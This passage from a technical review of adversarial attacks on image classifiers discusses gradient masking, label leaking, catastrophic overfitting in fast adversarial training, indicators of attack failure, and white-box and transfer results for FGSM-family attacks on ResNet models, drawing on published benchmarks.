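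These networks had no explicit regularization, such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights and tends to keep scores small. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the new loss lowered accuracy under FGSM by 8.71 points without weight decay and by 4.48 points with it. The effect should also be limited on torchvision's ResNet-50, which was trained with weight decay. It should be especially limited with the V2 weights, which were also trained with label smoothing, because label smoothing discourages very large score differences.

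### Why masking spoils a ranking

On a model with masked gradients, the best-scoring attack is the one least hindered by that particular defect. It may do worse than other attacks on a model with a different defect or none. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran APGD with two losses on several published defences, using 100 images for each. The table shows robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

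| Defence | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 3% | 68% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 2% | 20% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 0% | 0% |

Defensive distillation produces such extreme scores that cross-entropy gradients become numerically unusable. The difference-of-logits ratio avoids this because it works directly with the scores. The ratio does much worse against Turning a Weakness into a Strength and Deep Neural Rejection, which can both reject suspicious images. On Deep Neural Rejection, the scores of unusual images are nearly equal, so the ratio's denominator becomes extremely small. Someone who tested only defensive distillation would therefore conclude that cross-entropy is useless, while testing only Deep Neural Rejection would lead them to strongly prefer it.

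Gradient masking can also distort comparisons of FGSM variants. On a model that randomly resizes its input, DI should beat MI-FGSM even in a white-box test, because DI computes gradients on randomly resized copies of the image. That result wouldn't show that DI is the stronger white-box attack on an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Label leaking on ImageNet

Masking became a problem on ImageNet when researchers began to use single-step attacks for adversarial training. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* trained Inception-v3 on batches of 32 images, half of them attacked, with a random ε of up to 16/255 for each attacked image. One version used FGSM, and another used Step-LL, which takes a single step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The table shows each model's accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, clean and under the attack it was trained on.

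| Attack used in training and testing | Clean images | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step-LL | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The model trained on FGSM did up to 12 points better on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and they argued that the perturbation is so simple and predictable that the model learns to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used attacks that don't need the true label, or iterative attacks, whose perturbations are more varied. They recommended replacing the true label with the model's prediction.

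Label leaking accounts for only part of the high accuracy. If the model classifies a clean image correctly, its prediction is the true label, so both versions of FGSM produce the same attacked image. Switching to the predicted label can therefore affect only the 23.4% of images that the model misclassifies without an attack. Even if the model got all of those wrong after the switch, accuracy at ε = 8/255 would still be at least 88.7 − 23.4 = 65.3%. Testing only on correctly classified images, as is usual, hides label leaking completely because it removes every image on which the attack could have corrected a mistake.

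*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) questioned the original explanation after observing the same effect with attacks that did not use true labels. It found a slightly negative correlation between the gradients at clean and attacked images for perturbations of about 1 to 3 levels. On this account, a step in the direction of the gradient's sign lowers the loss, so the attack improves the prediction without revealing any label. The two explanations are compatible, and the second directly describes gradient masking.

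Iterative attacks showed that Step-LL training had added little robustness. At ε = 16/255, it raised accuracy under Step-LL from 29.5% to 73.9%. But under I-FGSM, a model trained in the same way had 23.2% accuracy, slightly less than the 25.9% of a normally trained model.

### A random step before FGSM

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had also found that iterative attacks transfer poorly, and hoped this would protect such models against attackers who couldn't access their gradients. Tramèr and colleagues, who proposed R+FGSM, showed that the protection was weaker than it seemed. They attacked the Inception-v3 trained on Step-LL, and an Inception-ResNet-v2 they had trained the same way, on 10,000 test images at ε = 16/256. R+Step-LL works like R+FGSM, using half of ε for a random step and the rest for a Step-LL step. The last column shows an iterative attack with two gradient steps.

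| Model | Error under Step-LL | Error under R+Step-LL | Error under two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception-v3, trained on Step-LL | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary training | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, trained on Step-LL | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception-v3 misclassifies 22.0% of clean images, and Step-LL raised that error rate by less than 5 points. Adding a random step before Step-LL (R+Step-LL) brought the increase to nearly 43 points, with no extra gradient calls. R+Step-LL also beat the attack with two gradient steps, which suggests that the gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction.

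Training on a single-step attack can lead to gradient masking because the attack uses the gradients of the model being trained. The model can lower its training loss by becoming robust or by developing gradients that produce weak attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found evidence of weak attacks in transfer tests. Step-LL examples from the adversarially trained Inception-v3 fooled an ordinary Inception-v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for examples from the ordinary Inception-v3. If the adversarially trained model had only learned to recognize the attack, its examples should have fooled Inception-v4 as often as the ordinary model's did.

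The gradient had not shrunk, since its average length was 0.17 in the adversarially trained model and 0.10 in the ordinary one. But the adversarially trained model's loss curved so sharply near the image that the gradient gave little information about the loss farther away. The perturbations from single-step and multi-step attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.02 in that model, compared with 0.13 in the ordinary one.

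R+Step-LL beat Step-LL by 10 points even on the ordinary Inception-v3, so a gain from the random step does not prove masking. An unusually large gain is better evidence, as is a random step that helps more than a second gradient step. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a related measure that compares a model's class scores for the FGSM and R+FGSM versions of an image instead of counting errors. The difference between these scores becomes large when the model starts to mask its gradients.

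Training on R+FGSM examples does not prevent gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way until it was over 90% accurate on R+FGSM examples, but its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was only 18.0%. Training on examples computed on other, fixed models worked better, because training can't weaken those examples. Two gradient steps then beat R+Step-LL again, as expected.

### Catastrophic overfitting

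A model can also develop gradient masking suddenly during training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises, while accuracy under PGD falls to about zero. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested it with 50 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
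|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step size 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step size 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step size 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Clean accuracy gives no hint of the failure, since the two models with no robustness are about as accurate as the others.

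Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a similar network through training. Around the 23rd epoch, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss PGD achieved had never been more than 5% higher than FGSM's. The two attacks would therefore appear about equally strong on a checkpoint saved just before the change, but PGD would appear far stronger on one saved slightly later. The cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 at the same time, so the linear assumption behind FGSM no longer held.

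Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that FGSM from the original image changes nearly every pixel by the full ε, so the model never learns to resist smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but pushing every pixel change to the full +ε or −ε. The model reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, versus 50.48% with normal PGD training, which is strong evidence against that explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation on average, since a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. As their explanation predicts, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 worked almost as well (45.35%) as FGSM with a random start (45.60%) when they stopped training before any collapse.

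*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that random starts help a model recover from catastrophic overfitting. It tested this by removing the random start and training on PGD examples for a few batches whenever the model collapsed. The model overfitted and recovered several times but ended up robust. A random start may both make collapses rarer, by shortening the perturbation, and help to end them, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation based on perturbation length.

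The pattern is different on ImageNet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-50 models with plain FGSM and got 42.1% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255, 30.6% at 4/255 and 20.6% at 6/255, with no collapse. With a random start, the model trained at 6/255 collapsed to 0.1%, although random starts had usually helped on the smaller datasets. They did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so the collapse may be partly due to chance. Still, the results show that single-step training doesn't always mask a ResNet-50's gradients, so each model needs its own test.

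The ResNet-50 that Wong and colleagues trained with a random start at 4/255 also seems free of gradient masking, with 30.18% accuracy under PGD. It is probably the adversarially trained victim in TransferAttack. It misclassifies about 45% of clean validation images, not the 36% estimated earlier from a similar model. The lowest attack success rate on this victim in TransferAttack is below that, so the benchmark's 1,000 images are probably easier than the validation set.

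Checking for catastrophic overfitting takes little compute. Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on one batch of training images during training, and stopped when accuracy suddenly dropped. Someone who downloads a finished model can run a similar check by comparing its accuracy under FGSM with its accuracy under a longer PGD run on a hundred images.

### Masking in published defences

*Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and none of the attacks reduced their robustness below the claimed level.

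Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defenses, had shown a clear warning sign in its original paper. It replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones, a step that has no useful derivative. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack at ε = 0.031, but only 67% under examples transferred from another model. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. With BPDA, white-box accuracy fell to 30%, well below that of the same kind of adversarial training without the encoding.

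Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off parts of the network. The original evaluation used only a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at each step of an iterative attack and fixing a numerical instability reduced accuracy to 0% at the same ε.

### Warning signs and innocent explanations

When a single-step attack beats an iterative one in a white-box test, the iterative attack is probably stuck or following bad gradients. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) considers this comparison the main use of FGSM results in testing a defence. But the iterative attack may also have had too few steps, or steps too small to reach ε. Plotting the success rate and the loss against the number of steps separates these cases. If both are still rising at the end, the attack needs more steps, and if the loss jumps up and down, a smaller step size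 may help. In transfer tests, FGSM often beats I-FGSM because I-FGSM overfits to the surrogate, so the same result there is not evidence of masking.

A transfer attack that beats a white-box attack may also indicate gradient masking. The adversarially trained Inception-v3 had an error rate of 26.6% under white-box Step-LL and 36.3% under Step-LL examples from an ordinary Inception-v4, with the same attack, images and ε. If these differ between the two tests, the gap may instead come from a larger ε, a better transfer attack or a success rate that includes images the victim had already misclassified. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* suggests looking at the images that only the transfer attack breaks and working out why the white-box attack missed them.

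Random search should not find adversarial examples within ε where gradient attacks find none. *Obfuscated Gradients* suggests trying at least 100,000 random points for each image, but that many attempts can make random search look better than it is. If one random point in 10,000 fools the model, 100,000 points will almost certainly include a success, while a single run of a sound gradient attack may miss. Giving the gradient attack several random starts makes the comparison fairer. Randomized models need more care because they sometimes misclassify even an unaltered image. A model that does so on 5% of runs has a 99.4% chance of doing so at least once in 100 runs. An apparent success should therefore count only if the model keeps misclassifying the image over repeated runs.

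The success rate should also rise with ε. When it falls, the usual explanation other than gradient masking is that a single-step attack has overshot. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* gives an example in an Inception-v3 without adversarial training. The model's accuracy under Step-LL was 30.8% at ε = 2/255 and 27.2% at both 4/255 and 8/255, then rose to 29.5% at 16/255. The success rate of an iterative attack can level off without masking if the number and size of its steps stay the same while ε grows. A success rate already close to 100% also has little room to rise.

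### Other losses, random starts and gradient-free attacks

Changing the loss is often the easiest remedy because the update rule stays the same. Pintor and colleagues attacked defensive distillation using the network's scores instead of its probabilities, and robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1%. The APGD results show that no loss is best for every model, so it makes sense to try at least two and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds. In a comparison of attacks, every attack should get the same choice of losses.

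*On Adaptive Attacks* reports that starting from several random points can raise the success rate by 10% or more. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* advises at least ten starts and, separately, suggests at least 1,000 iterations as a safe initial setting. Ten starts of 1,000 iterations take 10,000 gradient calls per image, which is practical for a small sample but slow for thousands of images. More starts and iterations don't help when the gradient is zero almost everywhere, as in a model that rounds its input.

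Gradient-free attacks use only the model's outputs. The most direct approach changes one pixel value slightly up and down, measures the difference in the loss and repeats this for every pixel value. For a 224×224 colour image, one gradient estimate takes 2 × 150,528 = 301,056 forward passes. Attacks such as NES and SPSA use fewer passes by changing many pixels at once in random directions. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted class, which makes them less sensitive to a noisy loss, but they need many more queries to find small perturbations.

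Gradient-free attacks can also fail for numerical reasons. In the earlier two-class example, the computed loss is exactly zero at m = 20 and stays zero after a small change to the image, so a gradient-free attack on that loss would measure no effect from any pixel. It should use the difference between the class scores instead. If a gradient-free attack succeeds on images where a gradient attack failed, that is strong evidence of masking or a badly run gradient attack. Its failure is weak evidence of robustness, since gradient-free attacks are usually less efficient.

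### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned many of these checks into six automated tests, each of which returns yes or no for an image.

| Problem | Test | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random draws (EOT) |
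| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different image that fails | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a different step size |
| Failed transfer | The image fools the model used to compute the attack but not the real target | Include the whole defence in the attack |
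| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even with unlimited ε | A different loss |

The test for incomplete optimization uses the best loss reached so far. Suppose an attack minimizes a loss that starts at 5.0, and its best loss is 1.2 ten steps before the end and 1.0 at the end. The last ten steps contributed 0.2 / 4.0 = 5% of the improvement, so the attack should continue. The test needs adjusting for the usual ten-step attacks, because the last ten steps are the entire run and any improvement triggers it.

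Pintor and colleagues found silent success, which AttackBench's wrapper prevents, in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Silent success is an error in the attack code, not gradient masking, but it also inflates measured robustness.

The indicators were tested on seven defences whose original evaluations were flawed, with 100 images for each. The table compares robust accuracy under the original attacks and after the fixes.

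| Defence | Original attack | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% (transfer attack) | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 3% |

The indicators detected problems in all seven flawed evaluations. They flagged neither of the two sound ones, which tested an ordinary WideResNet with 0% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained model with 48%. Pintor and colleagues chose most of the flawed evaluations because others had already exposed their flaws, so this is good evidence that the indicators catch known mistakes. Two sound evaluations are too few to estimate the indicators' false-positive rate, and the image models used MNIST and CIFAR-10, not ImageNet.

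APGD with unlimited ε failed on at least two of ten images for each of six more models, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion is too strong, because the failures could be false alarms. They prove that APGD can get stuck on these models, but not that it missed any adversarial examples at ε = 8/255. Proving that would require an attack that lowers robust accuracy at that ε. RobustBench uses a more direct check, and flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if a gradient-free attack gets a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based ones.

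Pintor and colleagues also warn that a model can pass all six tests and still be vulnerable to a stronger attack. A reasonable minimum before ranking FGSM variants is to run FGSM, R+FGSM and 100 steps of PGD on 100 images for each model. That takes 10,200 gradient calls per model, about as many as VMI-FGSM needs for 49 images. If a model shows signs of masking that the fixes don't remove, its results belong in a separate table, because an average that included them would partly reflect how well each attack works around that model's defect.

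## White-box results on ResNet classifiers

In the TransferAttack results that Wang and colleagues published in 2026, white-box FGSM fools ResNet-50 on 49.2% of 1,000 images at ε = 16/255. With the same ε and ten steps, I-FGSM fools it on 99.6% of the images, MI-FGSM on 99.9% and NI-FGSM on 100%. Taking several steps clearly helps, but these numbers can't show which iterative attack is best.

### A test that every iterative attack passes

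I-FGSM failed on four images, MI-FGSM on one and NI-FGSM on none. The results for I-FGSM and NI-FGSM therefore differ only on the four images where I-FGSM failed. The exact McNemar test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so even the largest difference among the three methods could easily be due to chance.

The test can still detect a clearly weaker attack. GRA, one of the attacks that sample neighbouring images, failed on 25 images, and the gap between it and NI-FGSM is far too large to be due to chance. GRA also transfers much better than the other three attacks, so choosing a transfer attack by white-box score would mean rejecting the best of the four.

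The test is too easy at ε = 16/255, which is many times larger than the attacks need for most images. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) attacked PyTorch's ResNet-50 on the 3,925 validation images of Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. I-FGSM and PGD each took ten steps of ε/4. The table shows the model's accuracy under attack, compared with 99.8% before.

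| Attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.3% | 92.2% | 92.9% | 93.7% |
| I-FGSM | 11.1% | 6.5% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| PGD | 13.0% | 7.3% | 3.7% | 2.6% |

At 2/255, I-FGSM beats PGD by 1.9 points, or about 75 images, which is more than chance would normally produce. At 8/255 and 12/255, the gap is at most 0.3 points and changes direction. Comparing white-box attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 therefore requires an ε of 2/255 or less, and even then the differences may be small.

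### Why FGSM fools only half of the images

The 49.2% overstates what FGSM achieved, because Wang and colleagues also count images the model had already misclassified. If the model gets 5% of the clean images wrong, FGSM fools it on 46.5% of the rest. If the clean error rate is 19%, as it is for PyTorch's newer weights on the full validation set, the figure drops to about 37%. I-FGSM's result hardly changes, so the gap between the two attacks is probably wider than 50 points.

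The gap between FGSM and I-FGSM shows that the loss is far from linear within 16/255 of these images, since the two attacks would otherwise do equally well. It is unclear how the non-linearity weakens FGSM. The single step may overshoot, or the gradient at the original image may point in a poor direction from the start.

The Imagenette results contain evidence of overshooting. Accuracy under FGSM rises from 92.3% at 2/255 to 93.7% at 12/255, so the longer step undoes more errors than it causes.

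Overshooting beyond 2/255 accounts for little of FGSM's failure. At ε = 2/255, accuracy is 92.3% under FGSM and 11.1% under I-FGSM, so FGSM misses adversarial examples for at least 81% of the images. Either FGSM's direction is poor, or a step smaller than 2/255 in that direction would work better. Räber and colleagues tested no smaller ε, so their results can't show which.

The data also partly explains the high accuracy under FGSM. A ResNet-50 choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes would be unlikely to reach 99.8% on clean images, so the test probably counted only the scores of the ten Imagenette classes. In that case, changing the model's top prediction from one breed of dog to another would not count as an error. The pattern across values of ε is more informative than the accuracies themselves, though accuracy may vary more with ε when there are 1,000 classes.

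The newer training recipe is the most likely reason FGSM did so much better on the older models described earlier. Neither curvature nor overshooting explains the difference. The strongest evidence is still that mixup made a ResNet-101 more robust to FGSM but left it defenceless against I-FGSM. The Imagenette results also fit, because Räber and colleagues report about 80% ImageNet accuracy for their ResNet-50, closer to the new weights' 80.9% than to the old weights' 76.1%.

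*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) also found that untargeted FGSM succeeded more often as ε grew, in attacks on 18 ImageNet models that all predate the new recipe. This evidence is weaker because the study used values of ε as large as 0.3 (about 77/255), at which FGSM severely damages the picture. Targeted FGSM never reached a 3% success rate and did worse as ε grew, presumably because a long step can land in some wrong class but rarely in the target class.

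The recipe and the curvature could both be part of the explanation, since the recipe may make the loss curve more sharply around each image. A direct test would be to run FGSM on both sets of PyTorch weights, using the same 1,000 images and a range of ε from 0.25/255 to 16/255. This would take only 2,000 gradient calls, one per image for each model. If FGSM succeeded with the new weights at 0.5/255 but failed at 2/255, the main problem would be overshooting. If it failed at every ε, the problem would be the direction of the step.

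### AttackBench's ℓ∞ results

AttackBench scores attacks by the smallest perturbations they find, which avoids the problem of a single, overly large ε. The table gives the running times and average ℓ∞ optimality scores of four of the five best attacks on the four ImageNet models that Cinà and colleagues used, three of which were adversarially trained.

| Attack | Library | Optimality | Running time |
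|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with targeted runs (APGD_t) | AdvLib | 99.2% | not compared here |
| PDPGD | AdvLib | 98.2% | 409 s |
| BIM (I-FGSM) | Foolbox | 98.0% | 1,294 s |
| APGD | AdvLib | 97.0% | 334 s |

The fifth attack, FMN, ranks between PDPGD and BIM. Both FMN and PDPGD search directly for the smallest perturbation, while BIM is plain I-FGSM run inside AttackBench's search over ε. Given enough steps, BIM, the oldest iterative variant, finishes within about a point of the best attack and slightly ahead of AdvLib's APGD. Its main disadvantage is running time, as Foolbox's BIM took almost four times as long as AdvLib's APGD, although both made about 1,000 forward passes. Only AdvLib can use a different ε for each image in a batch, which probably explains much of the difference.

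FGSM scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10, while Foolbox's BIM scored 94.6%. FGSM found adversarial examples for nearly all the images but usually needed a larger perturbation than the best attack. It also used far less computation, about 20 backward passes per image compared with 989 for BIM.

The 62.9% can't be compared directly with the ImageNet scores, because the ImageNet runs left out some of the implementations that did badly on CIFAR-10. Even among those that remained, the original APGD code scored far below AdvLib's version. The close scores at the top show that several good implementations perform about equally well, not that all iterative attacks do.

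Momentum helps a lot in transfer tests but seems to bring no advantage here. Cinà and colleagues note that the best attacks use it only occasionally, and that most of them normalize the gradient and reduce the step size during the attack. The CIFAR-10 results in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* allow a more direct comparison, because I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both took 20 steps of 0.15ε. At ε = 8/255, both reduced two of the eight models to 0% accuracy, and I-FGSM was stronger on the other six. It left the adversarially trained PGD-AT, a wide ResNet, with 48.3% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for MI-FGSM. On TRADES, the figures were 56.8% and 58.1%.

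A likely reason is that the running sum still contains gradients from earlier steps, which can move a pixel in the wrong direction once the attack nears a maximum. In a white-box attack, the latest gradient comes from the model under test, so there is less reason to combine it with older gradients than in a transfer attack.

### Adversarially trained ResNet-50s

Differences between white-box attacks are easier to see on adversarially trained ResNets, because these models still classify many images correctly under strong attacks at the usual ε of 4/255. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) ran three attacks on the same models and the same 1,000 random validation images. Two of these were FGSM, with one step of 4/255, and PGD, with 100 steps of 1/255 from a random start.

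The third attack was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020 as a standard test that needs no tuning. Its standard version runs four attacks in turn: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD aimed at nine wrong classes, a targeted version of FAB, and Square, a gradient-free attack. An image counts as broken if any of them succeeds. Testing an image that withstands all four takes about 1,900 gradient calls and up to 5,000 extra forward passes. *RobustBench* (2020) uses AutoAttack for its public ranking and reports that AutoAttack improved on almost all the robustness evaluations in the original publications.

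| Adversarially trained model | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues | 67.0% | 44.5% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues | 65.5% | 46.7% | 42.1% | 36.9% |
| ResNet-50, Robustness library | 63.4% | 42.7% | 34.3% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-101, Liu and colleagues | 71.0% | 51.3% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-152, Liu and colleagues | 72.4% | 54.6% | 49.6% | 46.7% |
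| ResNet-152 with feature denoising | 67.0% | 51.6% | 48.8% | 41.0% |

The attacks rank in the same order on all six models, with AutoAttack strongest and FGSM weakest. On the three ResNet-50s, PGD lowers accuracy by only 4.6 to 8.4 points more than FGSM does. On the ordinary ResNet-50 in the Imagenette test, I-FGSM led FGSM by almost 86 points at the same ε. The tests use different images and classes, but these differences are far too small to explain the contrast. The contrast fits earlier evidence from small networks that adversarial training makes a model closer to linear.

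FGSM is therefore a better attack on these models than its reputation suggests. On the ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues, it lowers accuracy by 18.8 points, while AutoAttack lowers it by 28.6. FGSM achieves about two-thirds of AutoAttack's effect with one gradient call, and the share is similar on the other two ResNet-50s. PGD achieves 82% to 90% of AutoAttack's effect with 100 calls. FGSM may be good enough for a quick check during training, but reporting its result as the Salman model's robustness would give 46.7% when the true figure is at most 36.9%.

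AutoAttack's lead over PGD could come from its extra computation, adaptive step sizes, multiple losses or gradient-free attack, but its targeted APGD runs probably contribute much of it. In AttackBench, APGD_t ranked first under the ℓ∞ limit on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without AutoAttack's other parts. Targeting several wrong classes gives the attack several directions to try, so it can still succeed when the direction that most lowers the true class's probability doesn't lead to a misclassification.

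The FGSM column needs some caution. Liu and colleagues list two adversarially trained vision transformers in two tables, with identical accuracies on clean images, under PGD and under AutoAttack, but different accuracies under FGSM. The two FGSM figures are 63.2% and 73.4% for Swin-B, and 55.9% and 69.2% for ViT-B. Either the two tables used different FGSM settings or at least one contains an error. The ResNets appear in only one of these tables, so their FGSM accuracies can't be checked this way.

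These results also leave the FGSM family largely unranked. Liu and colleagues used MI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM and the other momentum attacks only in transfer tests, so their white-box table compares FGSM with PGD and AutoAttack but doesn't compare the iterative variants with one another. Running I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM on the ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues, each with the same number of gradient calls and ε = 4/255, would fill this gap and take little compute.

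### Deeper ResNets

Early comparisons of ResNets of different depths used ordinary models. Su and colleagues tested ResNet-v2 with 50, 101 and 152 layers, and searched for the smallest ε at which I-FGSM could make the model predict a randomly chosen target class. They excluded images that the model misclassified before the attack. Deeper ResNets needed slightly larger perturbations, but the type of architecture mattered more than size.

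They also concluded that accuracy comes at the cost of robustness. For the models with the best combinations of the two, they fitted the formula

smallest ε = 0.029 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.062

with pixel values from 0 to 1. It gives about 4.7/255 for ResNet-152, which had an accuracy of 77.8%. Halving the error rate lowers the smallest ε by about 0.02, or 5/255. The formula can't hold for much better models, however, because it reaches zero at an accuracy of 88.2%, as if a classifier that good would fail without any perturbation.

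*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* moved the comparison to defended models in 2019. It plotted accuracy against ε for eight ImageNet models under white-box FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. Only two were ResNets, a ResNet-50 trained with adversarial logit pairing and a ResNet-152 with feature-denoising layers. The ResNet-152 was the most robust of the eight, but the two ResNets differed in training method as well as depth, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of depth.

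Liu and colleagues later trained ResNets of three depths with PGD at ε = 4/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 34.1% with 50 layers to 42.2% with 101 and 46.7% with 152. Clean accuracy also rises, from 67.0% to 72.4%, but this explains only part of the improvement, because the share of correctly classified images that remain correctly classified under AutoAttack grows from 51% to 65%. Depth therefore matters much more after adversarial training than it did in the 2018 tests, and the most accurate of these three models is also the most robust.

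A fair comparison needs models trained at the same ε. The ResNet-152 with feature denoising, trained at 16/255, scores 41.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, while the ResNet-152 trained at 4/255 scores 46.7%. At 8/255 the order reverses. The choice of attack also matters. Under PGD at 4/255 the two models are only 0.8 points apart, so PGD alone would suggest that they are equally robust.

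## Transfer results from ResNet to other models

In a white-box test, I-FGSM fools ResNet-50 about twice as often as FGSM does, but FGSM does better when the same images are used to attack other models. Wang and colleagues tested both attacks on 12 victim models in 2026, and FGSM had the higher success rate on every one.

The table gives their results for attacks computed on ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255. VGG-16 is a convolutional network and Swin is a vision transformer. The published averages cover 13 models, including the surrogate, and the last column gives the average over the other 12. All the rates count images that the victim misclassified before the attack.

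| Attack | VGG-16 | Swin | Published average | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 19.4% | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 15.7% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 28.1% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| NI-FGSM | 66.5% | 29.7% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8% | 53.5% | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| TI | 57.9% | 19.0% | 38.8% | 33.9% |
| SI | 70.2% | 43.5% | 47.9% | 43.5% |
| DI | 71.0% | 45.3% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
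| Admix | 79.9% | 58.2% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 88.3% | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 96.3% | 91.2% | 90.4% |

TI, SI, DI and Admix all build on MI-FGSM here. MEF, the best gradient-based attack, looks for an image whose loss stays high even at the lowest-loss points nearby. OPS, the best attack overall, combines image transformations with random perturbations.

### One step against ten

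Including the surrogate in the average favours iterative attacks enough to change the ranking. Two of them, I-FGS²M and VA-I-FGSM, have published averages of 31.4% and 32.3%, slightly above FGSM's. Without the surrogate, their averages drop to 25.7% and 26.7%, both below FGSM's.

FGSM beats I-FGSM by 15 to 18 points on the three convolutional victims but by only 2 to 4 on the four transformers, where neither attack works well. FGSM also fools VGG-16 (54.6%) more often than it fools the surrogate (49.2%), which fits the earlier evidence that the newer ResNet-50 weights resist single-step attacks unusually well.

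I-FGSM may transfer badly because it overfits or because it uses less of ε. A quick way to test this would be to take I-FGSM's final image and extend each pixel's change to the full ε in the same direction. If the result still transferred worse than FGSM, overfitting would be the better explanation.

On average, momentum more than makes up for the loss, but FGSM does better than MI-FGSM against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images (15.8% versus 13.3%). This may be because larger pixel changes are harder to remove.

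### Newer attacks that fall below VMI-FGSM

Wang and colleagues list 21 gradient-based attacks after VMI-FGSM, ten of which have a lower average than VMI-FGSM. They attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers.

However, some of the ten use far fewer gradient calls than VMI-FGSM. IE-FGSM averages two gradients per step, so ten steps need about 20 gradient calls. Its average excluding the surrogate is 38.3%, between MI-FGSM's 33.1% with 10 calls and VMI-FGSM's 48.8% with 210. I-FGS²M's formula has no momentum term, so its natural baseline is I-FGSM, which it beats by 4 points.

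The evidence against the original papers is stronger for attacks that transform the input. DEM, an early extension of DI, averages the gradients from several differently resized copies. Seven of the 15 attacks listed after DEM have a lower average than it does. Three of them, ATTA, LPM and MaskBlock, are also 8 to 10 points behind plain DI. Extra computation can't explain DI's lead, since DI needs only one gradient call per step. However, these three attacks may have settings that suit other surrogates better.

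### Comparing across categories

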